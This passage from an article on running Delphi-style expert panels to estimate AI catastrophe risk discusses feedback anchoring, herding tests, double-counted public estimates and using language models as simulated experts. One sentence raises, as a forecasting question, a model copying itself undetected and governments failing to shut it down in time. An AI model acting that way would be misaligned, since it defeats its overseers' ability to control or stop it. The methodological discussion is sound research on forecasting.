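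Members then revise their estimates privately, so they can change their minds or refuse to without losing face. They should start from a blank form, though they can ask to see their first estimate. A second questionnaire costs little. At the $167 per survey that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays, two rounds from thirty experts would cost about $10,000 in fees. The SaferAI ransomware model was far more demanding. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, and the researchers say one such model can take up to a month of part-time work.

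Finally, the organiser publishes both sets of answers, so that readers can see how far people moved and can use the first estimates if they distrust the discussion. The spread of the first estimates is also the better guide to how much the experts disagree. Hemming and colleagues exclude people who dropped out from the final average, and in the reef study including them made the groups slightly less accurate. On AI risk, the sceptics or the most worried members might leave in larger numbers, so the organiser should also publish the first estimates of those who left. Publication costs almost nothing, but in a small panel an answer of 95% could identify its author, so the organiser may have to omit the codenames.

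### What to show twelve experts

Suppose twelve experts give these first estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, in per cent: 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70. The median is 2.5%, the mean is 12.7%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.0%. All three are fair summaries, but the experts will compare their own estimates with whichever one they are shown.

Suppose everyone then moves a quarter of the way, in log-odds, towards the displayed number. That is roughly the weight people gave their neighbours' average in the experiment with groups of forty.

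| Panel estimate | Before feedback | After seeing the median | After seeing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Mean | 12.7% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Log-odds average | 3.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% |

An organiser who showed experts the mean and reported the median would announce that deliberation had raised the estimate by half, while one who showed the median and reported the mean would announce that it had cut the estimate by a third. The experts and their evidence are the same in both cases, and the only new information the experts receive is the one number they are shown.

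The best solution is to show all twelve answers on a chart, without a summary. The chart should use a log-odds scale, so that a member at 0.1% doesn't seem to agree with one at 5%. Some members will still look for the middle of the chart and move their answers towards it, but the organiser won't have picked that point for them.

Before seeing the answers, the organiser should also decide which average to publish, so that they aren't tempted to choose the one that makes the more convincing headline.

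### Measuring herding within the panel

Most panels show feedback to everyone, so their organisers can't tell what it changed. They could instead split the members at random after the first estimates, show the feedback to one half, and only invite the other half to reconsider. Both halves would then answer again. News in the meantime would reach both halves, and both would contain people whose extreme first answers would have become more moderate anyway, so neither should explain a difference between the halves.

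The organiser can compare the two halves by measuring what share of the distance to the panel's first median the members of each half move, in log-odds. For example, a member who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% when the median is 2.5% has moved 21% of the distance. If people who saw the feedback move 30% on average and the others move 10%, the feedback accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. Afterwards the second half can see the feedback and revise again, which adds one round but means nobody misses the discussion.

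Twelve people are too few for this comparison. If the shares typically differ between members by about 40 points, the comparison between two halves of six has a standard error of 23 points, which is larger than the effect. With thirty in each half, the standard error is about 10 points. A small panel can improve its chances of detecting the effect by using many questions and drawing lots separately for each, so that every member sees feedback on some questions and not on others. Related questions should share a draw, because feedback on catastrophe by 2050 would affect an answer about 2100.

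The result would measure influence, some of which is learning. If members revise once after reading the reasons and again after seeing the numbers, the organiser can tell which had more effect. A large shift after the numbers alone would look more like herding or anchoring than learning. To separate those two, the organiser could show some members a number and tell them that a computer drew it at random, preferably on a practice question. Showing a false median to a panel whose estimates may reach a government would be hard to defend.

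Questions that resolve within a year can show whether seeing others' answers made the estimates more accurate. The organiser might add twenty of them, on subjects such as test scores, AI-related accidents, new laws and company decisions, and apply the same random division. If feedback brings answers closer together without bringing the average closer to the truth, the panel has produced false consensus on those questions. The organiser should score individuals and the panel estimate separately. The questions should also cover varied subjects, because several about the speed of AI progress can amount to little more than one test.

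Good results on these questions would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a member who expects their forecast to be checked by next summer may be more careful about copying others than one whose forecast runs to 2100.

### When live feedback is the better choice

The full procedure takes one to several months, which is too slow if a company finds a dangerous ability in a new model and must decide within days whether to release it. A real-time Delphi with a blind first answer would be better in that case. The COHESION trial suggests that switching from rounds to real time would do little harm and that more people would finish.

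Live feedback also suits surveys that collect ideas or arguments, where later participants can build on what earlier ones wrote and no one intends to average the results. A busy prediction market works well for events that will resolve soon, such as whether a government will pass an AI law this year. For a question that stays open for years, organisers can let people update whenever they like, provided the software keeps each person's blind first answer.

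### Numbers that everyone has already heard

No procedure can make first estimates of AI catastrophe fully independent, because prominent researchers have been stating their "p(doom)" in public for years. Suppose each expert's own evidence suggests a risk of 1%, but each gives a weight of 30% to a famous estimate of 10%. If they average the two in log-odds, their sealed first answers will all be 2.0%. The panel would agree completely on twice the risk that its members' own evidence supports, and adding a thousand more experts like them would not change the result.

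The famous estimate may contain information, so giving it some weight can be sensible, but it is a mistake to count that information again for every member who has heard it. An organiser can roughly gauge this double counting by asking members, after their first estimates, which public estimates they remember and whether they have published one of their own. If members who remember high estimates also give high ones, they may have been influenced, although worried people may also pay more attention to alarming numbers.

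It also helps to ask narrower questions that have no well-known answer. Few experts will have heard anyone's probability that a company would detect a model copying itself within a month, or that governments would shut such a model down in time, so their answers are likely to be more independent. The organiser can compare these answers with the headline estimate, but multiplying the narrower probabilities together is risky because experts may imagine different events at each step.

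Members who have published an estimate may also be reluctant to change it. Revising in private protects them until the results appear, but a professor known for saying 50% may still not want to discover that the evidence supports 5%. The organiser can check whether these members revise their estimates less than the others do, but a smaller change could reflect either greater knowledge or pride.

### Panels of language models

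Language models could answer a questionnaire in minutes, and they don't drop out. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a model five expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Each role answered alone, read an anonymous summary written by another instance of the model, and answered again. To test models on questions with checkable answers, the researchers asked them to predict how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other systems. The predictions of the two leading models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98.

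Agreement among roles played by the same model is less informative. In a repetition of the SaferAI ransomware study, the answers of different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before feedback and 0.5 points after it. When two different models played the same role, their answers differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. Each role saw feedback only from roles played by the same model, so the roles settled on that model's view, much as the two groups of human experts settled on theirs. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

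Different models can also share an error. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was about the amount that paying victims hand over. But in each of two panels, run on models from different companies, four of the five roles multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, before seeing any feedback. When the researchers reworded the question, one model's answers came within 6% of the human median.

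If the simulated experts share most of their errors, a panel of fifty is hardly more informative than a panel of five. Human experts share errors too, but they at least have different memories and careers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues compared the two groups and found that the simulated experts' answers varied less. The total risk calculated from those answers was sometimes less than a tenth of the total from the human answers, though nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

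Questions about AI catastrophe raise another problem, because the models' training data probably includes the public estimates, as Kauk's results suggest. An organiser shouldn't combine the models' answers with those of human members, or show them to members as feedback before they make their first estimates. The models are more useful for testing the questionnaire. If eight out of ten simulated experts misread a question in the same way, the organiser can reword it before sending it to the human members.
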